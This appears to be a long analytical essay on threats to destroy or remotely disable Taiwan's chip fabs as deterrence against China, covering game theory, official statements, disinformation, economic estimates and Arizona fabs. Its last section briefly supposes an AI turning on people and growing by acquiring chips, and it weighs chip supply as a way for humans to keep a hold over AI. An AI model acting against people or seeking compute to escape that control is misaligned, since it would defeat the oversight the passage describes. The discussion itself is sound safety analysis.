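Solving such a game starts with the last decision. After an invasion, Taipei gets −80 if it keeps the fabs and −100 if it destroys them, so it keeps them. Beijing foresees this, expects to gain 7, and invades. Taipei would do better if it could force itself to destroy the fabs after an invasion, because Beijing would then expect to lose 10 and would not invade, leaving Taipei with 0 instead of −80.

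The threat can deter Beijing even if Beijing isn't certain that Taipei would carry it out. If Beijing thinks the fabs would be destroyed with probability p, invading is worth 7 − 17p, which falls below zero once p exceeds about 41 percent. But the more Beijing wants the island, the more convincing the threat has to be. If invading for working fabs were worth 15 instead of 7, p would have to exceed about 88 percent to deter an invasion.

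It is debatable whether Taipei would want to destroy the fabs. Leaders who expected prison or exile might care more about denying China the fabs than about the industry's future, and then the threat would be credible. But leaders who hoped for rescue would have a reason to spare the fabs, which would be worth a great deal to Taiwan if American forces later liberated it. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, add that Washington would have less reason to launch a counter-offensive once the fabs were gone. They conclude that a threat to demolish the fabs has limited credibility.

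Timing makes the threat even harder to carry out. Destroying the fabs early in a war would be premature because Taiwan might still win, but if the government waited, it might lose control of the sites. The people ordered to destroy the fabs would also have to live under the occupation, so some might refuse.

### Automatic triggers and outside parties

An automatic trigger, which "Broken Nest" suggested, would take the second decision away from Taipei. Beijing would then get −10 if it invaded and 0 if it did not, so it would not invade. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. But the trigger would deter Beijing only if Beijing knew about it, and the more Beijing knew, the better its chances of disabling the trigger first.

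With the values in the table, even an unreliable trigger could be worthwhile. If China were otherwise certain to invade, Taipei would lose 80 without a trigger and 100 with one that failed to deter. The trigger would therefore reduce Taipei's expected loss if it had more than a one-in-five chance of preventing the invasion.

False alarms can reverse that result. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 2 percent a year and a trigger would halve it. Taipei's expected loss would fall from 1.6 a year (2 percent of 80) to 1.0 (1 percent of 100). Suppose also that Taiwan would lose 40 by destroying the fabs by mistake, more than the 20 it would lose by destroying them after a conquest, because in peacetime it could have kept using them. A false alarm rate of 1.5 percent a year would then cancel the benefit.

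A rate that low would be hard to guarantee. Chinese exercises around the island use many of the ships and aircraft that an invasion would use, and earthquakes can cut power and communications. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missile launches because of sunlight on clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. With a fully automatic trigger, no one could make that judgment. If Taiwan kept a person in charge of the final step, Beijing could again hope that person would hold back.

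An outside party also changes the game, because its losses differ from Taiwan's. Suppose a foreign government would lose 30 if China captured working fabs and 25 if the fabs stopped. It would prefer to stop them, and Beijing would expect it to. But a government that does not bear Taiwan's losses might act too soon, while Taiwan could still win, or mistake a blockade for the start of an invasion. It could also do nothing, for example because it feared Chinese retaliation.

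### Taiwan's refusal

Taiwan's government has rejected the idea of an American attack on the fabs. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then the defense minister, was asked about it on May 8, 2023. According to Taiwan News, he replied that the armed forces were responsible for defending the island's strategic resources and would not tolerate anyone bombing its facilities, even for defensive purposes.

Chiu was talking about bombing by others, so his answer does not rule out Taiwan disabling the machines itself. But because he, as defense minister, described the fabs as something to protect, it is harder to believe that his own forces would wreck them. Beijing could also discount his answer, since a government that secretly planned to destroy the fabs would have good reasons to deny it to its own voters.

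The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict* reports that Elbridge Colby, an American strategist who now holds a senior post at the Pentagon, criticized such reluctance. He argued that if Taiwan did not show it was willing to destroy TSMC, China would see a lack of resolve and be more likely to invade. This is plausible if Beijing treats the fabs as a test of Taiwan's will to fight. But a government could be ready to fight hard because it wants to save its industry.

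Pollsters do not seem to have asked people in Taiwan whether they would destroy the fabs to keep them from China. In the closest poll, from February 2025, more than 80 percent opposed moving TSMC's advanced technology to the United States, according to the Taipei Times. That suggests a strong attachment to the company, but people who oppose giving its technology away in peacetime might still prefer destroying it to losing it in a war.

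People who expect the fabs to bring American help have a further reason to keep them intact. In a survey by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, 44.6 percent of respondents agreed that the chip industry was a "silicon shield" that could prompt the United States to send forces, and 47.9 percent did not (Taipei Times, 2023).

### What Americans have threatened

The bluntest American statement came from Robert O'Brien, the former national security adviser, in March 2023. He said in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023) that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands." He feared that China would otherwise control chips as OPEC controls oil. When the interviewer asked whether the plants would be gone, O'Brien said he could not imagine they would be intact. He did not say that Washington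 had a plan to destroy them.

O'Brien softened this at a press conference in Taipei on March 24, where he said that the industry would not survive a war with China and that only China was threatening the island (FTV News, *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan*, 2023). This made the loss of the fabs a prediction rather than a threat. If they would be lost in any war, Beijing does not need to wonder whether an American president would order them disabled.

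Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, was only describing the idea in remarks that are often quoted as support for it. On May 2, 2023, he told a conference of the Milken Institute, a think tank in California, that one of the "interesting ideas" for deterrence was to tell China that "we are going to blow up TSMC", according to The Washington Times (2023). *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (FTV News, 2023) reports that he also said this was not necessarily the best strategy and that the Taiwanese disliked it. When Michèle Flournoy, the former defense official, objected, he replied that he was not promoting the idea, only reporting that American policymakers were debating it.

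Colby's statements matter most because President Trump later made him under secretary of defense for policy. In 2023 Colby wrote that it would be "insane" to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched. He added that its fate was "not just a Taiwanese decision", according to Data Center Dynamics. In 2024 he called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan, meaning the least that Washington should do. Colby was a private citizen when he wrote these posts, so they show what a senior official believes but do not commit the government.

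There is little evidence of an actual American plan to destroy the plants. According to some accounts of Bloomberg's October 2022 article, White House contingency planning included destroying them. But Robbins (2023), in *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips*, quotes the article as calling the planning "purely hypothetical" and saying that a scorched-earth plan was not under consideration. Former officials with Pentagon ties told Bloomberg that the government should prepare such a plan.

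Whether Washington would want to destroy the fabs depends partly on whether it could still buy their chips. Flournoy objected to the enormous economic cost of destroying them. McKinney calls this a strange argument, because the invasion itself would have devastated Taiwan and disrupted the world economy. He thinks Flournoy's position implies that Washington would keep buying chips made in occupied Taiwan, and so accept the conquest in return for semiconductors. McKinney is right that the war would cause much of the damage. But a president facing a chip shortage might well want to be able to keep buying from the fabs, and Beijing could encourage this by promising to continue exports.

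An American attack on the fabs would also be an act of war. If the United States bombed them before China captured them, it would be attacking a partner that was still defending itself. If it waited, it would be bombing territory held by Chinese troops and risking the wider war that McKinney and Harris wanted to avoid.

Recent American policy gives Beijing some reason to doubt that Washington would take such a risk. Colby told senators at his confirmation hearing that Taiwan was "very important" but not an "existential" interest, according to Brookings (2026). According to a June column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), President Trump has frozen a planned $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, said it could be a bargaining chip with Beijing, and hinted that he is reluctant to defend a place 9,500 miles away. A president unwilling to fight for the island might still order a single strike on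 the fabs, or ask an ally to turn off the machines inside them.

### ASML and the Dutch government

Turning off the machines from abroad would not require bombing. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. In the Taipei Times (2024) version, anonymous sources said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines off remotely. They also said that the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion. TNW (2024) reported that ASML could enable a shutdown through the software updates that the machines need.

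All of this comes from people Bloomberg did not name. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House and the Pentagon did not reply. The version in the Bangkok Post began by saying plans were in place, but the details in both versions describe only an ability, not a plan for using it. Nobody said who would give the order, or under what conditions.

Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, came closest to confirming the report. When a lawmaker asked about it two days later, he answered, "it can be done," according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). He explained that anyone could remotely stop a machine connected to a network. McKinney took the report and Wu's reply as signs that Taiwan and the Netherlands had adopted a version of the original proposal and were advertising it. That seems to read too much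 into them, since Wu was speaking generally about networked factories and did not say Taiwan would use the ability.

Little new information has become public since. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, ASML told American officials in 2026 that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had made and monitored them online. It was responding to an accusation that one had reached China. The online connection makes a remote shutdown more plausible, but ASML could receive data from a machine without being able to stop it.

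The Dutch government is unlikely to settle the matter in public. In June a member of parliament asked the trade minister in writing about the American accusation. Sjoerdsma (2026) replied in July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the cabinet does not publicly discuss the content of its contacts with individual companies or other countries.

In some ways the Dutch would find the threat easier to carry out than Taiwan would, because they would not be destroying their own main industry and ASML has a strong interest in keeping its technology from Chinese engineers. The Nexperia dispute showed that a Dutch government will sometimes act against Chinese interests, but China retaliated with an export ban that disrupted European and Japanese carmakers, and it could punish the Dutch again. Dutch relations with Washington have soured over the MATCH Act, so an American request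 might not be enough to persuade the government.

McKinney mainly doubts whether the signal would arrive. China could cut Taiwan's undersea cables before invading, and Chinese ships have already cut the two that serve the Taiwanese island of Matsu. Satellites could carry the signal instead, but McKinney considers Taiwan's contract with the operator OneWeb inadequate. OneWeb's satellites do not pass data to one another, which makes the network easier to jam than Starlink.

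The Dutch could send the command before the cables were cut, but they would have to act before they were sure that an invasion was coming. Alternatively, the machines could be designed to stop if they lost contact for long enough, so that cutting the cables would trigger the shutdown. This would cause more false alarms, since an earthquake or a shipping accident could also break the connection. Nobody has reported that ASML's machines work like this.

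A mistaken shutdown would do less harm than a mistaken demolition if ASML could reverse it. In the earlier example, if Taiwan lost 2 instead of 40 from a false alarm, the trigger would be worthwhile even with a false alarm rate of almost 30 percent a year. But the example assumes that a shutdown threat would still halve the risk of invasion, and the threat would deter less if China could also reverse the shutdown.

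The reported ability to shut machines down remotely covers only EUV machines, so using it would leave Beijing the older DUV lines, which it has the best chance of running. Bloomberg's sources also said that EUV machines soon stop without ASML's spare parts. If so, a remote shutdown would mainly make them stop sooner. It would matter more if China could keep the machines running for years by using parts from some to repair others.

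### From a journal article to "blow up TSMC"

The idea of destroying the fabs has had a clearer effect on politics in Taiwan than on Beijing's military plans. In December 2021, a month after "Broken Nest" appeared, the website of China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a long rebuttal. Its headline accused American scholars of urging Taiwan's governing party to destroy TSMC. The headline was hostile but fairly accurate in saying that Taiwan would be the one to destroy the fabs.

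Other versions blamed the United States. Robbins relates that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found about 2,900 suspicious items from Chinese accounts beginning that month. Many were about TSMC, and one claimed that the United States would blow the company up. They usually left out that China would have to invade first. Before Taiwan's local elections in November 2022, new messages claimed that Washington was hollowing out TSMC and that the DPP had sold the company to the Americans.

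A September 2022 video, in which a computer voice read over still photographs, claimed that US Treasury secretary Janet Yellen had confirmed an American decision to destroy TSMC. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found no such statement in her speeches, on American government websites or in the news. It traced the story back to the 2021 article, which had expressed its authors' personal opinion. A social media post that linked to the video claimed that the Americans had blown up the Nord Stream gas pipeline and argued that they would therefore hardly hesitate to destroy a chipmaker.

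A broader rumor followed in February 2023. It began with a commentator in Washington, who wrote a flippant tweet about President Biden's "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Someone translated the tweet into Chinese and posted it on Facebook, and the Taiwanese channel CTI News picked it up, according to The Wire China's *Why is one of Taiwan’s largest media groups spreading anti-U.S. rhetoric?*. Columbia Political Review found that Tsai Cheng-yuan, a Taiwanese politician, introduced the commentator on the channel as a renowned journalist. China's foreign minister repeated the rumor of this "plan" a month later.

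Moulton's remarks in May 2023 fitted the story well. Users of Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, shared a clip titled "Bomb TSMC to contain the mainland", which left out his statement that he was not promoting the idea. Moulton accused the Chinese Communist Party of "selectively clipping" the video, according to Focus Taiwan's *Remarks about blowing up TSMC 'selectively clipped'* (2023). Chen Chien-jen, then Taiwan's premier, also said editors had taken the words out of context. But Hioe (2023), a Taiwan-based writer, thought Moulton had given material to people who wanted to raise doubts about the United States.

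By 2025 Beijing had less need to make things up. Chen Binhua of the Taiwan Affairs Office responded to Colby's posts by saying that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block, which they would destroy if they could not have it (Global Times, *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'*, 2025). Chen's image was crude, but Colby had written that the decision was not Taiwan's alone. McKinney blames the disinformation campaign for discrediting a proposal that left the decision to Taipei, but Americans who wanted to take that decision away did some of the damage.

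In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Sacks warned that such talk would weaken trust in Washington and the will to resist. Yadav and Reason see a similar danger if Taiwan carried out the threat, since Beijing could claim that it had tried to save the industry while the "separatists" destroyed it. They also think Taipei might interpret American advice to destroy the fabs as a sign that little direct help was coming. But they allow that some people might see destroying the fabs as a symbol of defiance.

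Polls support the first half of Sacks's warning better than the second. In Academia Sinica's 2023 survey, months after the Moulton clip, 65.4 percent still believed the American president's pledge to protect Taiwan. Confidence in American credibility had declined by the academy's March 2026 survey, according to the Taipei Times. Yet the newspaper also reported that 58.7 percent said they would resist an invasion "at all costs" even if the United States sent no forces. The figure was 56.5 percent if American forces did come, so willingness to fight hardly seems to depend on them. Answers in peacetime may not predict behavior in a war, and the frozen arms sale and tariffs could explain the loss of trust at least as well as stories about TSMC.

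### Sweden's iron mines

McKinney and Harris cite the precedent of Sweden, which stayed neutral in the Second World War while selling iron ore to Germany. Gunnar Hägglöf, a diplomat who negotiated Sweden's wartime trade, described its policy in *A Test of Neutrality* (1960). Sweden let Germany know that it would wreck its own mines if attacked, and Germany never attacked. Hägglöf is a good source on what Sweden threatened because of his position, but a weaker one on why Germany held back, and he was describing a policy he had helped carry out.

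Germany bought roughly eight to ten million tonnes of Swedish iron ore a year between 1940 and 1943, but historians disagree about how much it needed the ore. Rolf Karlbom, in *Sweden's Iron Ore Exports to Germany, 1933–1944* (1965), considered the supply vital to the German war effort. Alan Milward replied in *Could Sweden Have Stopped the Second World War?* (1967) that Germany depended on Swedish ore much less after capturing the French ore fields in the summer of 1940.

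If Milward is right, the threat to the mines lost much of its force just as German troops were occupying neighboring Norway. Germany still did not invade, so something else was probably restraining it. Sweden kept supplying ore in exchange for German coal and other goods. It also made concessions that strained its neutrality, such as letting German soldiers on leave cross the country by train from 1940 to 1943. Germany was getting most of what it wanted without invading, and from June 1941 it needed its divisions in the Soviet Union.

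Trade therefore probably did more than the threat to keep Germany out, though the two worked together. Germany could buy the ore, so it had little to gain from an invasion, and the threat meant that invading might end the shipments it was already receiving. When Sweden cut off its exports in 1944, Germany was too weak to do much about it, so the threat was never properly tested on its own.

Sweden's continued ore shipments helped to prevent a German invasion of Sweden, but Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 partly because it feared that Britain would stop the ore shipments passing through the Norwegian port of Narvik.

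Taiwan is in a worse position than Sweden was. Export controls have already reduced the supply of Taiwanese chips that China would lose by invading. Sweden's threat was also easier to believe because carrying it out would have done Sweden less lasting harm. The ore would still have been in the ground, so Sweden could have reopened its mines after the war, whereas Taiwan might never rebuild its lead in chips. Germany wanted Sweden mainly for its ore, but Beijing would still want Taiwan without its fabs.

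## Who would lose if the fabs stopped, and how that is changing

A threat is easier to believe when carrying it out would hurt the target more than the side that made it. Published estimates suggest that China would lose more than the United States if the supply of Taiwanese chips stopped, and that Taiwan would lose more than China. These relative losses are changing as TSMC builds fabs in Arizona and China reduces its reliance on Taiwanese chips.

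### What the estimates count

The most detailed recent figures come from Bloomberg Economics (2026), the news company's research unit. It modeled the first year of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan and, separately, a year-long blockade without a war. Both estimates combine the effects of missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. In the war scenario, all trade between the United States and China ends and shipping in the region suffers. In the blockade scenario, the two countries impose 50 percent tariffs on each other.

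An older study looked only at chips. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, hired the consulting firm McKinsey to find out what would happen if companies could get no chips from Taiwan. The results were confidential until February 2026, when Mickle described them in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

| Fall in output (percent) | War (Bloomberg Economics) | Blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | No Taiwanese chips (McKinsey) |
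|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40 | 12.5 | not reported |
| China | 11 | 8.9 | 16 |
| United States | 6.6 | 3.2 | 11 |
| World | 9.6 | 5.3 | not reported |

A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, close to the $10 trillion that Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024, according to Taiwan News. The 40 percent figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars, not a result of the model.

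McKinsey's estimate of the losses from missing chips alone is larger than Bloomberg's estimate for an entire war, probably because they make different assumptions about how well factories cope with a shortage. If a carmaker gets 30 percent of its chips from Taiwan, Bloomberg Economics assumes that losing them would cut its output by about 30 percent. But if every car needs one chip that only Taiwan makes, output would fall to zero. If all chip-using industries stopped completely, Bloomberg's estimate of the world's loss in a war would rise from 9.6 percent to more than 15 percent. The chip companies that paid for McKinsey's study also had a reason to welcome a high figure, since Congress was considering subsidies for them that year.

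In both studies, China loses a larger share of its output than the United States, probably because so many of the world's electronics factories are in China. McKinsey's estimates of the losses are closer in dollars, at $2.8 trillion for China and $2.5 trillion for the United States. Part of the gap in Bloomberg's blockade figures must come from the tariffs, which would hurt China more because it sells more to the United States than it buys.

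A war over Taiwan would badly hurt the economies of America's allies. Bloomberg Economics expects output to fall by 23 percent in South Korea, 14.7 percent in Japan and 10.9 percent in the European Union. The Public's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU* puts the fall in Germany at about 14 percent. Such losses would add to the pressure on Japan, Germany and the Netherlands to lift an embargo on captured fabs.

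### How much of the damage the fabs would cause

Dividing the blockade figure by the war figure, which gives about four fifths, doesn't show how much of China's loss in a war would come from losing the fabs, because the damage from missing chips overlaps with the damage from lost exports. For each industry, Bloomberg Economics counts only the larger of the two. If a Chinese industry would lose 30 percent of its output for lack of chips and 20 percent for lack of foreign customers, the model uses 30 percent. Keeping the fabs running would reduce that loss by only 10 percentage points.

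China could also protect itself at other countries' expense. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China, which has about a third of the world's capacity for older types of chips, would stop exporting its chips in a war. On that assumption, Chinese factories would be short of about 30 percent of the chips they need. Outside China, output would fall by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for other products that use chips.

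Michèle Flournoy objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year, and McKinney replied that an invasion would already have done massive damage. Flournoy's figure may come from the Rhodium Group, a research firm that put the cost of a blockade alone at $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2023). It now looks low, since Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost nearly $6 trillion.

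McKinney's argument is stronger for the first year, because in Bloomberg's war scenario Taiwan's chips stop reaching the world whether or not anyone disables the fabs. Disabling them would therefore add little to the loss.

Flournoy's objection is stronger for the years after that. Suppose the lack of Taiwanese chips costs the world $6 trillion in the first year, and the annual loss then shrinks by a third each year as other fabs expand. If the fabs restarted after one year, the total loss would be $6 trillion. If demolition kept them closed for three years, it would be nearly $13 trillion. But if an embargo would have kept them idle for three years anyway, demolishing them would add nothing to the loss in that period.

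Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, warn that a major disruption of Taiwan's chip supply could reduce world output by as much as the Second World War did, or more. They also feared that disabling the fabs would make the worst outcome permanent, an objection McKinney dismissed because he wanted it to be permanent. But every other buyer of the chips would have to go without them for as long as Beijing did.

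### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC's planned investment in the United States has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. In July 2026 it announced four more fabs, all for chips at 2 nanometers or below, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). The full plan is for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. News reports of twelve fabs include the packaging plants.

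The latest total for TSMC's US investment is in dispute. On December 4, 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Brie Stimson, 2026) reported that this could bring the total to $365 billion, and President Trump gave the same figure. TSMC said the total was still $265 billion, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026). Wei may have been referring to the money announced in July.

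Much of what these totals count has not been built yet. The first fab makes 4-nanometer chips. The second should reach volume production in 2027, a year earlier than planned, according to Construction Owners. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported that by April 2026 TSMC had only begun early work on the fourth fab and the first packaging plant. Still, Arizona already produces a lot of chips. Apple's Tim Cook said at the December ceremony that more than 100 million Apple chips would be made there by the end of the year, according to Deutscher.

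AI chips from Arizona still depend on Taiwan. Nvidia's first American-made AI chip came out of the Phoenix fab in October 2025, but it had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The Taiwanese government also has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first, so Arizona is usually a generation behind.

American chip designers were slow to order from factories in Arizona because chips made in the United States cost over 25 percent more. Paying extra would put a company at a disadvantage every year without a war, and if war came, its competitors would be short of chips too. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told Mickle that executives therefore do nothing. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs to change this, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants 40 percent of Taiwan's chipmaking to move to the United States.

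That is far off. Mickle reports that the United States will still make only about 10 percent of the world's chips of all kinds in 2030, about the same share as in 2020, because other countries are building fabs as well. Lien Hsien-ming forecast that the American share of TSMC's advanced processes would be below 15 percent in January 2029. Taiwan will probably still have well over half of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2030, and perhaps three quarters.

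The new fabs should still reduce the damage from a stoppage. In the Bloomberg Economics report, industry analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million of the German carmakers' vehicles at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, as advanced production grows in the United States and Europe. Smaller losses could make it easier for Washington and its allies to accept the disabling of Taiwan's fabs, which would make a threat to disable them more credible.

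### Export controls and the loss China would face

China's dependence is falling too, partly because of American policy. McKinney argues that the more chips the United States withholds from China in peacetime, the smaller the shock would be if a war cut off the rest.

Suppose Chinese companies use 100 advanced chips a year, 60 from Taiwan and 40 from Chinese fabs. If a war stopped Taiwan's fabs, they would lose 60 chips a year. Now suppose that before any war, export controls cut the Taiwanese supply to 20 and Chinese fabs raised their output to 50. The companies would have 70 chips a year instead of 100, but they would lose only 20 of them in a war.

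The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC's chips in 2020, and Bloomberg Intelligence now expects the company's own supply chain to give it some protection in a war. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo still use phone chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek, most of which TSMC makes, so a war could hurt them badly. McKinney's argument has limits because the controls mainly affect AI chips and particular companies such as Huawei. Most Chinese manufacturers can still buy Taiwanese chips for ordinary products, so China would still suffer heavily if the fabs stopped, though its AI companies would lose less than they would have before the controls.

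China could reduce its dependence without matching TSMC's best chips, because cars and household appliances mostly use older types. Liberty Times' *Taiwan's "Silicon Shield" May Fail* (2026) summarizes an American magazine article with a forecast that China will have over 30 percent of the world's capacity for these older chips by 2030. The magazine article also gives the cost of a 30-day stoppage of Taiwan's fabs as $10.6 trillion, but that appears to be Bloomberg's figure for a full year of war.

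In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed reversing the policy. Washington would let Huawei have its chips made at TSMC again and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best AI chips. It would also tighten the controls on chipmaking machines, so that China's own fabs fell behind. China would then depend on Taiwan again and have more to lose from a war.

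The obvious drawback is that China would get much more computing power for AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2026 that it would be "a big mistake to ship these chips", as quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Washington was then moving to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to China. If Congress also passed the MATCH Act, American policy would begin to resemble Thompson's proposal, though for different reasons.

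The case for the restrictions depends heavily on how soon AI becomes decisive. ICLE, a research center for law and economics, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI has a large effect sooner. If it does, delaying China by a few years could be worth more than a stronger deterrent. AI chips are also a poor way to make China dependent, because a data center keeps working after deliveries stop, whereas a phone factory without chips has to close.

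### Whether Beijing might want the fabs to stop

The threat to disable the fabs can deter Beijing only if it would regret losing Taiwan's chips. If AI became decisive and American companies depended on those chips much more than Chinese companies did, Beijing might welcome a stoppage.

Thompson gave an early version of this argument in February 2025. China's military position has improved with time, so Beijing has usually had reason to wait. But if the United States were about to gain a military advantage from AI that China could not match, Beijing would do better to act sooner, especially while the United States depended on Taiwan for the chips behind that advantage.

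Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, add that the opportunity would not last, because stopping Taiwan's fabs will slow American AI much less once TSMC's American plants can do their own packaging and research. They think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, so the temptation would be greatest in the next few years. Xi has also told China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027.

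In the earlier example, in which a war costs China 70, invading was worth 7 to Beijing if the fabs kept working and −10 if they were disabled. Suppose Beijing would also gain 25 if the United States lost its Taiwanese chips. With the fabs disabled, Beijing would get that gain whether it won or lost, so invading would be worth 15. With the fabs working, it would get the gain only if it won, so the expected gain would be 17.5 and invading would be worth 24.5. The threat would still make invading less attractive, but Beijing would invade anyway.

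In this example, the threat stops working once Beijing values the American loss at more than 10. It would backfire above about 57, because Beijing would then prefer the fabs to be disabled.

Beijing could also interrupt the supply without invading. According to *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, China's coast guard could inspect every ship leaving the port of Kaohsiung, so that TSMC could make chips but not export them without Beijing's consent. Since chips are light and usually travel by air, China would have to control flights as well. If it did, it could hold back Nvidia's chips and let through those for Chinese factories. The estimates in which China loses more than the United States don't cover this case, because they assume that nobody gets any chips.

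Taiwan could respond by refusing to make chips for Chinese customers or by turning off the fabs' machines. Turning them off would keep Beijing from controlling who gets the chips, but it would also cut off American buyers, which may be what Beijing wanted.

There are reasons to doubt that Beijing would take such a risk. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter more than AI in Beijing's decision, and they point to China's fragile economy and corruption in its armed forces. Chinese leaders may also think that Americans exaggerate how soon AI will match human intelligence. Defense One (2025) noted that Chinese state media had begun to take seriously the idea that this could happen by 2029, but that is weak evidence of what Xi believes.

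The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that coercion would be riskier for Beijing if more countries depended on Taiwan for AI, because more of them would have a reason to help defend the island. This is plausible for an open attack, but a slow campaign of inspections might not bring the same response, particularly if China kept most customers supplied.

A stoppage would also leave the United States with the AI chips it already had. Suppose American companies run 10 million AI chips and add 5 million a year, while Chinese companies run 2 million and add 1 million a year from their own fabs. After two years, the American companies would normally have 20 million chips against 4 million. If they received no new chips, they would have 10 million against 4 million, so their lead would shrink from five times to two and a half times. If China caused the stoppage with a blockade, Bloomberg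 Economics expects it would lose 8.9 percent of its output in the first year. China's leaders would probably accept that loss only if they thought AI was about to decide the contest between the two countries.

### Goldstein's argument against fighting for the fabs

If Beijing might attack Taiwan to cut off the US chip supply, the United States might fight to protect that supply. Lyle Goldstein, a specialist on China's military, argues against doing so in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (November 2026). He accepts that TSMC's Arizona plants should in theory make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. But he fears that they will give it a large economic interest in protecting the island, and that TSMC's investment may come to look like "a large bribe" for American protection. In his view, protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed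 China that cares far more about the outcome than the United States does. An earlier paper from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, also concluded that chips do not justify risking such a war.

Bloomberg's figures support Goldstein on narrow economic grounds. Bloomberg estimates that the United States would lose 3.2 percent of its output in the first year of a blockade and 6.6 percent in a war, so fighting to recover the chips would roughly double the loss, not counting deaths or the risk of nuclear war. If McKinsey's figure of 11 percent is more accurate, losing the chips would be worse than Goldstein suggests. But that would justify fighting only if the war got the fabs running again, and it would be more likely to wreck them.

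His argument about Arizona is less convincing. Each plant that can operate without Taiwan gives Washington less reason to fight for the island, so the investment should eventually weaken the interest that worries him. His concern makes more sense for the next few years, while the Arizona plants still rely on TSMC's packaging and research in Taiwan.

Beijing could have reason to believe that Americans might fight for the fabs even if doing so would not make sense. If that belief helps prevent an attack, a president who publicly ruled out fighting for chips could make war more likely.

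## The view that the chip supply gives people a hold over AI

Some researchers who study the risks of AI see the concentration of chipmaking as an opportunity. If people decided that AI had become too dangerous, or found an AI acting against them, they could cut off the supply of chips as long as nearly all of them came from a few companies.

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

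1. Advanced AI runs on specialized chips, and it needs more of them to become more capable or to run more copies of itself.
2. Only a handful of companies can make these chips.
3. Those companies depend on human engineers, on suppliers in several countries, and on governments that can regulate or close them.
4. People could therefore stop the supply of new chips or ration it.
5. So an AI that turned on people would lose its means of growth.

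If the supply of AI chips had stopped at the end of 2025, the world would have had only about half as much AI computing power a year later as it would have had with steady shipments. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, based on each chip's peak speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100 equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, or 18 million a year at the same rate.

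Governments have also restricted part of the supply before. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). New American export controls then all but closed the Chinese market to Samsung, even though it is a South Korean company. This supports the fourth premise, but the size of that month's shipments, worth about $1.4 billion, suggests that buyers saw the controls coming and stocked up.

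### The AI chip chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to compare the steps of the chain. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a single supplier gives 10,000 and four equal suppliers give 2,500. American regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and every step in the table exceeds that level.

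| Step | Leading suppliers | Share (percent) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | 66 | about 4,800 |
| Design software | Top three companies | 74 | 2,030 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | about 90 | at least 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | about 57 | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90 | 8,100 |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100 | 10,000 |

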